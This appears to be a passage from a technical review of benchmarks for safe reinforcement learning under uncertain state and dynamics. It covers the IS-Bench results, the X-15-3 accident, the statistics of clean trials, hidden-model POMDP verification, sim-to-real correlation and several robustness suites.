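*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a shared set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses five of them, in which a simulated point robot or car reaches goals, pushes objects or presses buttons. The agent receives images from forward and rear cameras, which can leave it unsure of its state. The tester would probably have to change the dynamics separately, as Xiao and colleagues did when they added an external force to an older suite, Safety Gym.

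*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a better basis for a benchmark. It lets testers state constraints explicitly and inject repeatable disturbances into state measurements, control inputs and inertial properties such as mass. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers it more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation to real robots, for much the same reason. A tester can use it to run a two-by-two design on matched episodes and count constraint violations in each cell.

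The suite can also supply the equations of motion in symbolic form, which would help the tester calculate an ideal belief. The agent must not have access to the equations for the altered system, because they would remove its uncertainty about the dynamics. The tester would still have to design ambiguous scenarios and choose when each change occurs.

In *IS-Bench* (2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues score household robots on the order of their actions as well as the final result. A robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate ends in an acceptable state, but it has already contaminated the food. The benchmark has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks, each attached to a particular step. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before the step, such as wiping the plate, and the rest require one afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

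GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. When Lu and colleagues told it to reason about hazards first, its overall completion rate fell to 53.8% because it completed fewer tasks unsafely, while its safe completion rate stayed at 33.8%. When they told it the exact safety conditions, it completed 67.5% safely, so a large part of its difficulty was recognizing the risks. Newer models may do better, but the scoring method remains useful.

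An agent can score well on safety recall, one of the benchmark's measures, by doing little. Safety recall is the share of triggered precautions that the agent takes, and an agent that does little triggers few. When instructed to reason about hazards, the small model InternVL3-8B completed 18% of tasks and had a recall of 64.3%. GPT-4o without that instruction completed 81.3% and had a recall of 61.5%. The safe completion rate ranks them more sensibly, at 10.6% for InternVL3-8B and 33.8% for GPT-4o.

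*IS-Bench* tests state uncertainty without dynamics uncertainty. A robot may have to open a cabinet to discover that a plate is dirty, but each action has a fixed, predictable effect. The score also does not depend on how long a danger lasts, so turning off the stove one step later counts the same as turning it off ten steps later.

### Dangerous probes and sudden changes

Trying to learn can be dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot has to descend a ramp, and there is a 10% chance that its brakes are too weak to hold it. It can test them gently on level ground, which is harmless but reveals weak brakes only half the time. It can also brake hard at the top of the ramp, which always reveals weak brakes but sends a robot that has them over the edge 20% of the time. If either test reveals weak brakes, the robot stays off the ramp.

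| Plan | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Descend without testing | 10% |
| Gentle test only | 5% |
| Hard test only | 2% |
| Gentle test, then hard test | 1% |

A rule against any risk during a probe would limit the robot to the gentle test, with five times the risk of the best plan. The tester should count violations during probes in the same total as all other violations, so that a dangerous probe is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

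Safety limits that tighten with uncertainty can also block the test movements that would reduce it. Suppose a robot measures each movement with an error of 5 centimetres. To learn its wheel response to within 0.1, it needs about 6 commands of 20 centimetres, or 625 commands of 2 centimetres. If the limit allows only the smaller commands, learning is a hundred times slower, so the uncertainty persists and the limit stays tight. Klenske and Hennig's cautious controller got stuck in a similar loop, which ActSafe is designed to avoid. Sometimes the robot can back away from the wall before testing its wheels.

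A change in the middle of an episode is harder to handle than one at the start, because the agent is already moving and has reason to trust its model. CARL's training environments stayed the same throughout each episode, as did those Xiao and colleagues used to train the part of SafeDPA that identifies current conditions. That part uses a window of recent states and actions. If the window were 40 steps long, at 20 steps per second, it would mix old and new behaviour for two seconds after a change, during which a car travelling at 2 metres per second would cover 4 metres.

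Banerjee and Goan introduced their disturbances during the walk, after step 50. A benchmark should also vary when the change happens, since losing a wheel beside an obstacle is more dangerous than losing it on an open straight. It should include runs in which the fault disappears, because an agent that has learned to compensate for weak brakes may brake too hard once they recover.

### The loss of X-15-3

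The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft. On November 15, 1967, the third one built broke up during a high-altitude flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The adaptive controller raised its gain (how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error) until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered it. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model reproduced the slow drift in heading, the spin and the controller's final oscillation, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin. They concluded that the adaptive gains could not cope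 with such a large change in the dynamics.

A modern adaptive controller completed the same manoeuvre in their simulation, and they argue that it would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely. That claim is much broader than their evidence supports, because they worked from a transcript, without recorded flight data, and simulated a failure that affected only the controls.

Later NASA work describes something closer to compound uncertainty. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and attributes the loss to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and to their effect on the pilot's decisions. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces these failures to electrical arcing in a wingtip experiment. The arcing left the pilot without reliable control and disrupted the computer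 that supplied his flight data, and he had no reliable backup at high altitude. He also appears to have read his main attitude display as if it were in a different mode.

The arcing began one minute after launch. Adams reported two malfunction lights 21 seconds later, and a member of ground control soon noticed signs of a control problem. Yet the flight controller kept telling him he was in good shape, and he carried on with the planned experiments. Two minutes and 33 seconds after first reporting the lights, he radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into a dive. The adaptive controller then drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and the resulting loads tore the aircraft apart.

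Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction. If a benchmark measured only detection time, 21 seconds would look like a good result, so it also has to record how long the agent takes to change its behavior.

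## How much a passed test can prove

The third X-15 completed 64 flights before the one that killed Michael Adams. A record that long does not rule out a sizeable risk. An aircraft with a 4.6% chance of breaking up on each flight would complete 64 in a row about one time in twenty.

A tester who calls an agent safe may mean that it has a low average failure rate over some distribution of conditions, that it performs acceptably in the worst of a stated set of conditions, or that it will be safe on a physical robot. An agent's average performance over a set of conditions is at least as good as its worst case in that set, but an agent with a good average can still perform badly in some conditions. Neither result proves how a physical robot will behave if both come from a simulator.

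### Clean trials and the average failure rate

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, and the approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards.

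| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean runs on a physical robot are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost half the time.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to decide whether a customer should accept a policy whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% despite one failure takes 473 trials. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the bound drops below the target will pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

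GS and colleagues repeat the test over a grid of sensor-noise and actuator-noise levels to map where the policy is reliable. In a grid of 100 cells, each tested at 95% confidence, up to five could pass wrongly on average. A Bonferroni correction for all 100 raises the number of clean trials needed in each cell from about 300 to about 760.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose an agent always fails when a wheel is loose and never otherwise, and a wheel is loose in one trial in 1,000. The agent has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. The tester would then correctly conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time, but it would still fail every time on a robot with a loose wheel.

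### Why the unit is a whole deployment

GS and colleagues' bound requires a fresh reset before each episode, with no hidden dynamics carried over. An agent that keeps its memory or changed weights from one episode to the next breaks this condition. If it draws the wrong conclusion about its wheel in the first episode, it may fail in all the rest.

Suppose an agent misdiagnoses its fault in 10% of deployments and fails every episode of those deployments, but never fails otherwise. A tester runs ten deployments of 30 episodes each. There is a 35% chance that all 300 episodes are clean. If they are, a tester who treats the episodes as independent will report a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 10%. If the tester instead counts the result as ten clean deployments, the upper bound is 26%.

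Statisticians often correct for correlation between episodes in the same deployment by dividing the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of episodes in each deployment and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30 episodes per deployment and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 300 episodes carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. But the tester has to estimate r from the failures, which is impossible if there are none. Counting each deployment as a single trial avoids the need to estimate r.

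*A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three simulated robots repeated a navigation task for 30 rounds. The robots kept their network weights and past experience throughout and shared summaries of each round. With the full system, they reached the goal in all 90 cases. Ninety independent successes would give an upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate. But the robots learned from one another in a single run, so there is only one independent trial, and one success gives an upper bound of 95%. The paper rightly describes the 90 records as correlated and its results as descriptive.

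Each trial of an agent that adapts across episodes should start with the agent as shipped, use a newly drawn fault and starting position, and run for a fixed number of episodes. If 300 such trials of 30 episodes each pass without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deployments would have a violation in their first 30 episodes. That takes 9,000 episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on hardware. The result does not cover later episodes, and the agent may have learned something harmful by then. An agent with fixed weights that empties its memory after each episode needs fewer episodes to test, because each one can count as a trial if the tester also redraws the fault.

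### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, random trials mostly confirm that ordinary conditions are safe. A tester can instead search for failures, for example by using an optimizer to adjust the wheel response, sensor noise and starting position to bring the agent as close as possible to a violation.

Suppose an optimizer searches for conditions that make the agent fail, and finds 40 failures in 10,000 simulations. That 0.4% is not an estimate of the agent's failure rate, because the optimizer chose the conditions. All 40 failures may come from one small range of conditions, which a robot might encounter once a week or once in a million years. If the optimizer ran more simulations under those conditions, it might find 400 failures with the same agent.

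A single failure found by a search proves that the agent can fail in the simulator, so it can refute a claim of worst-case safety. It also gives engineers a case to study. A search that finds no failures proves much less, unless it covered every possibility.

Importance sampling can estimate an agent's failure rate in deployment from tests that are harder than deployment. The tester oversamples dangerous conditions by a known factor, then reduces the weight of those results to match how often the conditions actually occur. Suppose a wheel is loose in one deployment in 1,000, but the tester makes it loose in 500 of 1,000 simulated deployments. The agent fails in 100 of those 500 and in none of the 500 with sound wheels. It therefore fails 0.2 of the time when a wheel is loose, and its estimated overall failure rate is 0.2 × 0.001, or one in 5,000. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need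 about 500,000 deployments to see 100 failures.

This estimate assumes that sound wheels are almost perfectly safe and that wheels come loose in one deployment in 1,000, but the test has established neither. The 500 clean deployments are consistent with a 0.6% failure rate with sound wheels, 30 times the estimated total. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving policies, but that the real distribution of conditions is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

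### Checking a policy against every member of a family

For a small enough problem, a tester can replace sampling with an exact calculation. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) defines a hidden-model POMDP as a finite family of POMDPs that have the same states, actions and observations but can differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One member is the true environment throughout a run, but the agent does not know which.

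Each member of the family can stand for one value of θ, such as a wheel being sound or loose. Unlike the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, the family has no prior probabilities. A policy's robust value is its expected score in the member where it does worst.

In the main example, an agent has to cross a small grid to an exit without hitting an obstacle, which can be in any of three places. The agent cannot observe its position, but it can detect an obstacle in its current row. Wind sometimes pushes the agent south. A policy optimized for one obstacle location does well when the obstacle is there, but for at least one other location it hits the obstacle an average of one or more times.

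The robust policy is a finite-state controller, a table with a fixed number of memory nodes. For each node and observation, the table gives the probability of each action and each next node. Two nodes are enough here. The agent uses them to work out where the obstacle is, and it moves up at least twice to allow for the wind. Each hit takes away 100 points, and the robust value corresponds to at most a 2% chance of a single hit, wherever the obstacle is.

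The check that establishes such a figure has five steps:

1. Choose one member and pair each environment state s with each memory node n. The controller and the member's dynamics together fix the probability of moving from any pair to any other. If z is the observation in state s, that probability is η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s, a, s′), where δ is the controller's table of actions and η is its table of next nodes.
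2. Write one equation for each pair, setting its value equal to the immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that can follow. Solving the equations gives the exact expected score from the start, with no sampling error.
3. Repeat this for every member and take the lowest score. This works for three members but is too slow for 100,000.
4. To avoid listing every member, group those in which a given action in a given state has the same effect and reward. From the starting cell of the grid, all three members behave identically. In a cell that may contain the obstacle, one member deducts 100 points and the other two do not.
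5. Let an imaginary opponent choose the most damaging group at each step. The opponent may switch members during a run, so it can do at least as much harm as any fixed member, and its result is a lower bound on the score in all of them. If the bound is too pessimistic, divide the family and repeat.

Galesloot and colleagues use a verification tool called PAYNT to carry out the search and identify the worst member.

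The distance-only robot is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose it starts one metre from the target, on either side with equal probability, and moves one metre at a time. Its controller has one node for "drive right" and one for "drive left". It starts in "drive right" and changes node whenever the distance grows. With correct wiring, the robot takes one step from the left and three from the right, or two on average. With reversed wiring, these counts swap, so the average is still two. The controller therefore always reaches the target with either wiring. With only one node, the robot would drive away forever half the time.

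### Results on large families

Galesloot and colleagues alternate between finding the member of a family on which the current controller does worst and adjusting the controller to do better there. They tested the method on families of 81 to about 131,000 members. One family has about 12,000 arrangements of five obstacles on an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers drew ten members and trained one controller for its average score on them and another for its worst score.

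| Expected score | Average over the ten | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the average | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| Trained for the worst case | −133 | −149 | −220 |

A benchmark that reported averages would rank the two controllers in the opposite order from one that reported worst cases. The ten members also gave far too optimistic a picture of the second controller, which never scored below −149 on them but scored −220 somewhere in the full family. Training with access to every member improved that score to −206.

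The advantage did not hold on a family of 140 network-scheduling problems, where four of the five methods that worked from only ten of the problems did slightly better in the worst case than the method that used all 140.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues extend this approach to larger problems. They train a recurrent network by ordinary reinforcement learning, then train a second network to imitate its actions with a memory limited to a few discrete values. Running the second network on each combination of memory value and observation produces the table for a finite-state controller. They use PAYNT to check the controller against the whole family, add the member on which the controller performs worst to the training set, and repeat the process.

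| Family | Members | States per member | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299 | 295 |
| Fixed obstacles | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone (chance of reaching the goal) | 3,200 | 44,000 | 1% | 59% |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

The earlier method still performs better on the small problems. On the drone and moving-obstacle problems, it was so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to one memory node, so it did worse there partly because it had no usable memory.

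The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, not the network it imitates. On one large family, the performance gap between the two widened as the network improved. An imitating network with unrestricted memory kept up with the original, so the researchers attribute the gap to the controller's limited memory. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the controller and accept its lower performance. Even when a guarantee is exact, the performance it guarantees can be unacceptable. One drone, for example, reaches its goal only 59% of the time in the worst member of its family.

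### What the check leaves out

The calculation needs a complete model with a finite number of states. A model of a seven-jointed arm that rounds each joint to ten positions and ten speeds has 100⁷, or 100 trillion, states, even without any objects on the table. By comparison, each member of the largest family above has 262,000 states.

To be certified this way, the policy also needs a small, fixed memory. The controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted by imitation had between three and ten nodes on average. A network that updates its weights during deployment would need a separate node for every set of weights it could reach, so this method cannot certify it in practice. Checking a given controller is decidable, although finding the best one is undecidable in general.

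The member stays fixed during a run, so the modeller needs another way to represent a wheel that comes loose halfway. The modeller can add "wheel now loose" to the state and make the moment of failure part of the dynamics, but this makes the model larger.

The result covers only the listed members of the family. If the family contains only the friction values 0.2 and 0.4, the check proves nothing about 0.3. Galesloot and colleagues note that a finite family can approximate a continuous range to finite precision, but the tester needs a separate argument that the agent would also pass at the values in between.

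### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Several recent studies ran the same robot policies in simulation and on real robots. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated copies and compared four vision-language-action models in six scenes, with 20 real runs per model per scene. It measured agreement between simulated and real scores by their Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line. The average correlation was 0.9 and the lowest was 0.81. On LIBERO, the standard simulated suite, nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

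*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real outcomes over seven tasks, with three to five policies per task and 25 runs of each. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks and four policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 for tasks that include deformable objects. Other simulators have been checked less. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real outcomes on only one task, because its scenes are so difficult to recreate in reality.

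With so few policies, a high correlation can arise by chance. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, four policies would produce a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten, and three policies would produce 0.88 or more about one time in six. Consistent results across many tasks are better evidence, although the tasks mostly reuse the same policies.

Simulated scores can also correlate with real ones without being close to them. In Ranawaka and colleagues' dish-stacking task, two policies succeeded in all 25 real runs but scored 34% and 64% in simulation. A third scored 40% in reality and 0% in simulation. The correlation is 0.88, but nobody could have predicted the real success rates from the simulated ones. The direction of the error also varies. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points below real success, while *Interactive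 World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a learned simulator whose scores were slightly too high.

The agreement between simulated and real scores may disappear when the setup changes. Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their own seven tasks with the PolaRiS tools and found correlations between −0.40 and 0.82, except for one task where the scores varied too little to calculate a correlation. They had not first given each policy a little extra training on simulated images, a step Jain and colleagues consider essential. With that step, however, the simulated score measures a retrained copy of the policy rather than the original.

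Simulator tests are especially unreliable for policies trained in the simulator, and can miss both failures and improvements on the real robot. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a policy on simulated demonstrations to throw away trash. It succeeded 97% of the time in simulation and never on the real robot. Training with more varied objects raised its real success rate to 28%, but its simulated score stayed at 97%.

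### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Badithela and colleagues use a simulator without assuming that it is accurate. They run a policy on n real cases and on simulated copies of the same cases, then on many more simulated cases. In its simplest form, their estimate is

real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

For example, if the large simulation gives 0.50 and the real robot scores 0.15 higher on average than its simulated copy, the estimate is 0.65. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from how much the gap between real and simulated scores varies from case to case, and extra simulation cannot reduce it. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the method improves on the real trials alone only when the paired scores have a correlation above 0.5.

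This requirement is harder to meet than ranking policies, because the simulator has to predict which cases will be difficult for a single policy. With 60 pairs, one policy for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 over four starting positions, but when the researchers dropped the most difficult position, it fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. In the two better cases, the method saved at least 20% to 25% of the hardware trials.

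Adding simulations to real trials helps estimate average performance but does not reveal rare failures. For the first policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty real trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.9%.

These studies also provide little evidence about agents that are unsure of both their state and their dynamics. Jain, Ranawaka, Badithela and their colleagues tested robots in normal working order. Jain and colleagues combined real dynamics with simulated images and found that most of the error came from the images. However, they used default physical parameters for contact and describe their modelling of the dynamics as relatively simplistic. A simulator may rank robots correctly when they are in normal working order and still predict wrongly how one behaves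 with a worn joint. A tester could check this by adding a known weight or delay to both the real and the simulated robot and comparing how much performance each loses.

### When the real dynamics lie outside the tested range

An agent can pass every test within a range and still fail outside it. Suppose a controller tries to bring a robot from position x to zero by commanding u = −x, and the robot moves by θu, so its next position is (1 − θ)x. In tests with θ from 0.5 to 1.5, the error at least halves at each step. When θ is greater than 2, the same controller makes the error grow at each step.

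| True θ | Error after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 (tested) | At most half as large | Settles quickly |
| 1.9 | 0.9 times as large | Settles slowly |
| 2.1 | 1.1 times as large | Swings ever more widely |
| −1 (reversed wiring) | Twice as large | Runs away |

Neither the average nor the worst result in the tested range would show that the limit is at 2. A confidence bound would not show it either, because it holds only if future conditions come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

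A test that varies delay and wheel response separately can also miss failures that occur only when both change, even if it covers the full range of each. If the position reading arrives one step late and θ is 0.8, the swings shrink by about 11% per step. If the reading is current and θ is 1.5, the error halves each step. But if the reading is late and θ is 1.5, the swings grow by 22% per step.

Adaptation may only move the limit. Suppose the controller divides its command by an estimate of θ but caps the estimate at 1.5. When the true θ is 2.1, the estimate settles at 1.5 and the error shrinks to 0.4 times its size at each step, so the robot is safe where the fixed controller failed. When θ is above 3, the swings grow again. A tester can find such limits in simulation by widening the range of θ until the agent fails, then report how far they are from the conditions the robot is likely to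 meet.

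## What the simulated control suites test

Several public suites already corrupt an agent's sensors, delay its commands or change the physics of its body, so a tester who wants to measure compound uncertainty doesn't have to build a simulator from scratch. How useful each suite is depends on whether it can hide the state and the dynamics in the same run, whether its protocol also tests each difficulty alone, whether the evaluator can read the true θ, whether θ can change partway through an episode, and whether the suite records safety violations.

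### Two bodies and a spring

Control engineers were testing controllers under uncertainty about both state and dynamics long before these suites existed. In the early 1990s they adopted a small shared problem for comparing robust controllers, which keep working when their model is somewhat wrong. Two bodies, each of mass 1, are joined by a spring and slide along a line without friction. The controller pushes the first body but measures only the position of the second. The spring's stiffness, k, can be anything from 0.5 to 2. The controller therefore lacks part of the state (the first body's position and both velocities) and part of the dynamics (k).

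These two unknowns are coupled. The spring pulls on the second body with a force of k times its stretch, so if that body accelerates at 1 unit, the spring may be soft and stretched by 2 units or stiff and stretched by 0.5. The first body is in a different place in each case. Left alone, the bodies complete a cycle in 2π/√(2k) seconds, which is 6.3 seconds for the softest spring and 3.1 for the stiffest, so watching them for a few seconds can distinguish the two cases.

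A controller can pass these tasks without separating the hidden state from the hidden dynamics. A typical solution is a fixed controller that stays stable at every stiffness in the range and never estimates the stiffness. Success is therefore not evidence that an agent worked out either the state or the dynamics. A benchmark can guard against this by including, as a baseline, the best non-adaptive policy the tester can find. If an adaptive agent scores no higher than this baseline, the task did not require adaptation.

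### The Real-World RL Suite

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, introduced the Real-World RL Suite, which includes ready-made combined tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, they apply nine difficulties at once:

- commands take effect three steps late
- observations arrive three steps late
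- rewards arrive ten steps late
- commands carry random noise
- observations carry random noise
- each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking at its last value
- each sensor has a 1% chance of dropping to zero
- ten meaningless numbers join the observation
- one physical parameter, such as the length of a pole, varies between episodes

The medium and hard levels make all of these more severe and force the agent to repeat each command for two or three steps.

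The researchers trained two standard algorithms under each set of conditions, with five runs of 30,000 episodes per task. The table shows the average scores for one of them, D4PG. The last column is calculated from those scores, as explained below.

| Task | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average loss per difficulty that would explain "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 | 4.9% |
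| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 | 5.3% |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 | 2.3% |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 | 9.9% |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the easy combination surprisingly difficult, because the algorithms still came close to their best performance when they faced each of its nine difficulties alone. However, nine small losses can add up to a large one even if the difficulties don't interact. On the cart and pole, the combination removed 44% of the clean score. Nine separate losses of 4.9% would add up to the same amount, and an agent that lost only 4.9% could fairly be described as close to its best.

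The humanoid's collapse is harder to explain this way, since each difficulty would have to remove almost 10%. The printed settings suggest another reason. For the other three bodies, the easy range of the physical parameter includes its default value. For the humanoid, the default joint damping is 0.1 and the easy range is 0.6 to 0.8, so damping is at least six times as high as in the clean task. The label "easy" obscures this large change to the dynamics.

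The published scores therefore can't be used to separate the effects of state uncertainty, dynamics uncertainty and the two combined. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the difficulties one at a time, at levels that include those in the combined tasks, and plotted the results. But they did not test the sensor problems as one group and the changes to the dynamics as another. Some of the nine difficulties also belong to neither group. Late rewards make training harder but don't give the agent false information about its state, and the ten meaningless numbers only distract it.

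If commands and observations are each delayed by three steps, the agent waits six steps to see the effect of a command. The fair comparison is therefore with a single delay of six steps, not with two separate delays of three. The single-delay tests include 6, 12 and 18 steps, which are the totals for the three levels.

Delays are also a poor source of ambiguity. An agent can distinguish six steps of command delay from six steps of observation delay only by the timing of rewards, although the first changes the dynamics and the second hides the current state. The same command is best in both cases, because it will act on the body six steps after the moment shown in the agent's latest observation. This symmetry is harmless, like the one that let the distance-only robot reach its target.

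The suite has separate switches for delays, noise and physical parameters, so a tester could run a two-by-two design without modifying it. One factor would be noisy, stuck and dropped sensors, and the other would be a command delay and a changed body. The results would also depend on the agent's memory. The two published algorithms used networks with no recurrent layers, which had no memory of recent commands and couldn't be used to estimate a pole's length from its past swings. Adding memory may remove part of their drop in performance.

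The tester chooses how the physical parameter varies and can hold it at a known value. One schedule makes it drift in one direction and then reset, like a machine that wears out until someone repairs it. The parameter changes only between episodes, so the suite can't represent changes within an episode, such as a wheel coming loose during a drive.

The suite can record safety violations. On the cart and pole, for example, it checks the cart's position and acceleration and the pole's speed near the balancing point. The published combined tasks leave these constraints out, but a tester can turn them on. By default, the agent's observation then includes a list showing which constraints currently hold. A tester who wants to hide the state should turn this list off, because it could reveal part of what the faulty sensors conceal.

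### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger and more flexible set of over sixty tasks, from walking robots to dexterous hands. Its "disruptors" can alter the state or reward that the agent observes, the agent's commands before they take effect, or the environment itself, for example its gravity or the length of a robot's leg.

Gu and colleagues state that users of the suite can select several disruptors at once, and their own example pairs one on observations with one on the environment. A tester could therefore run an agent with neither disruptor, with each alone, and with both. Banerjee and Goan describe the suite as evaluating each type of disturbance separately, which is a fair summary of most of the published experiments but not of what the software can do.

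However, the suite's overview lists environment changes only for the eleven standard walking and control tasks built on the MuJoCo physics engine and the twelve robot-arm tasks from robosuite. The remaining tasks have disruptors only for observations, rewards and commands. Random noise on commands makes their effects less predictable, but it is a weak form of dynamics uncertainty. If the noise averages zero and is independent at each step, the agent has no lasting fault to discover.

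This gap matters most for safety. Nine tasks have explicit safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a ban on falling, but none of them has changed dynamics. In the published safety experiments, Gu and colleagues disturb a walking robot's commands, its observations or the safety cost reported to it. To count violations after a change in the robot's body, a tester would have to add the constraints to an ordinary walking task.

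The main single-agent experiments show how the suite is normally used. Gu and colleagues add noise to a simulated running robot's observed state in some runs and to its commands in others. Performance falls faster when the agent has not trained with the noise. Other experiments vary two things together, such as gravity and wind, but both are part of the dynamics. In the gravity example, gravity varies between normal and double strength from one episode to the next.

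Disruptors can also act at any step, at fixed intervals or at random, so the suite can introduce a change in the middle of an episode. It can apply disruptions only during testing, which is the right setting for evaluating how an agent handles a fault that nobody anticipated.

One unusual mode uses a language model as an adversary, which receives the true state and the latest reward and returns a false state for the agent to see. A four-legged robot lost more reward under these false readings than under random noise limited to the same range. This is a demanding test of state uncertainty, but the model's instructions are only to disturb the agent. They don't require a false reading to match what the robot would see with a different body or different gravity, so the readings may mislead the agent without being ambiguous.

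The usual number of training runs would be too small to measure an interaction. Gu and colleagues generally train three agents per condition in the single-agent tasks. If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, and the tester trains new agents for each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√3, or 1.15σ. Reducing it to a quarter of σ would take 64 runs per cell. Testing the same trained agents in all four cells takes far fewer training runs, because differences between agents largely cancel out.

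### Suites that vary only the dynamics

Benjamins and colleagues' library, CARL (unrelated to the cautious adaptation method of the same name), adds adjustable "context", such as gravity, friction or limb length, to familiar control tasks. Of the 145 context settings, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. The tester can show the context to some agents and hide it from others.

The true context is always available to the evaluator, and Benjamins and colleagues suggest using it to check what an agent has learned about its environment. This would supply the θ half of the Epistemic Gap that Banerjee and Goan want to measure. But scoring beliefs about each property separately can penalize an agent for failing to learn something that no agent could. In CARL's pendulum task, the angular velocity ω changes at each step by

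Δω = [(3g/2l) sin φ + 3u/(ml²)] Δt

where φ is the pendulum's angle from upright, g is gravity, l is length, m is mass, u is the agent's command and Δt is the length of the step. Gravity, length and mass affect the motion only through g/l and ml². Doubling gravity and length while dividing the mass by four leaves both unchanged, so the two pendulums move identically under every command. An evaluator should score the agent's belief about these two combinations, or compare the belief with the ideal posterior, which would be just as unsure about the three separate values.

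The pendulum also shows how much the severity of a change can matter. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent at the default settings and then varied one property at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. When they lowered the maximum speed, the agent did badly below 0.7 times the default and abruptly better above it. Performance changed more smoothly when they varied the length. A tester who tried only one reduced speed could conclude that maximum speed was either critical or irrelevant, depending on whether the speed tried was below or above 0.7 times the default.

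CARL's framework can also hide the state, since it has separate observation channels for state and context, and either can be partial or noisy. But most of the tasks give the agent a list of state variables, and the published experiments vary the context while leaving those variables visible. Two tasks, a racing car and a Super Mario game, use images instead. In the other tasks, a tester would have to add noise or hide variables to make the state uncertain. The context normally stays fixed within an episode, and the experiments score reward, with no separate measure of safety.

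*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a different kind of adaptation. The agent has plenty of data from a source environment, such as a simulator, and a little from a target environment that differs only in its dynamics. The benchmark has 80 walking and running tasks, 18 mazes and 24 hand-manipulation tasks. In the walking and running tasks, friction or gravity ranges from a tenth to five times its usual value, a joint loses part of its range, or a limb changes size.

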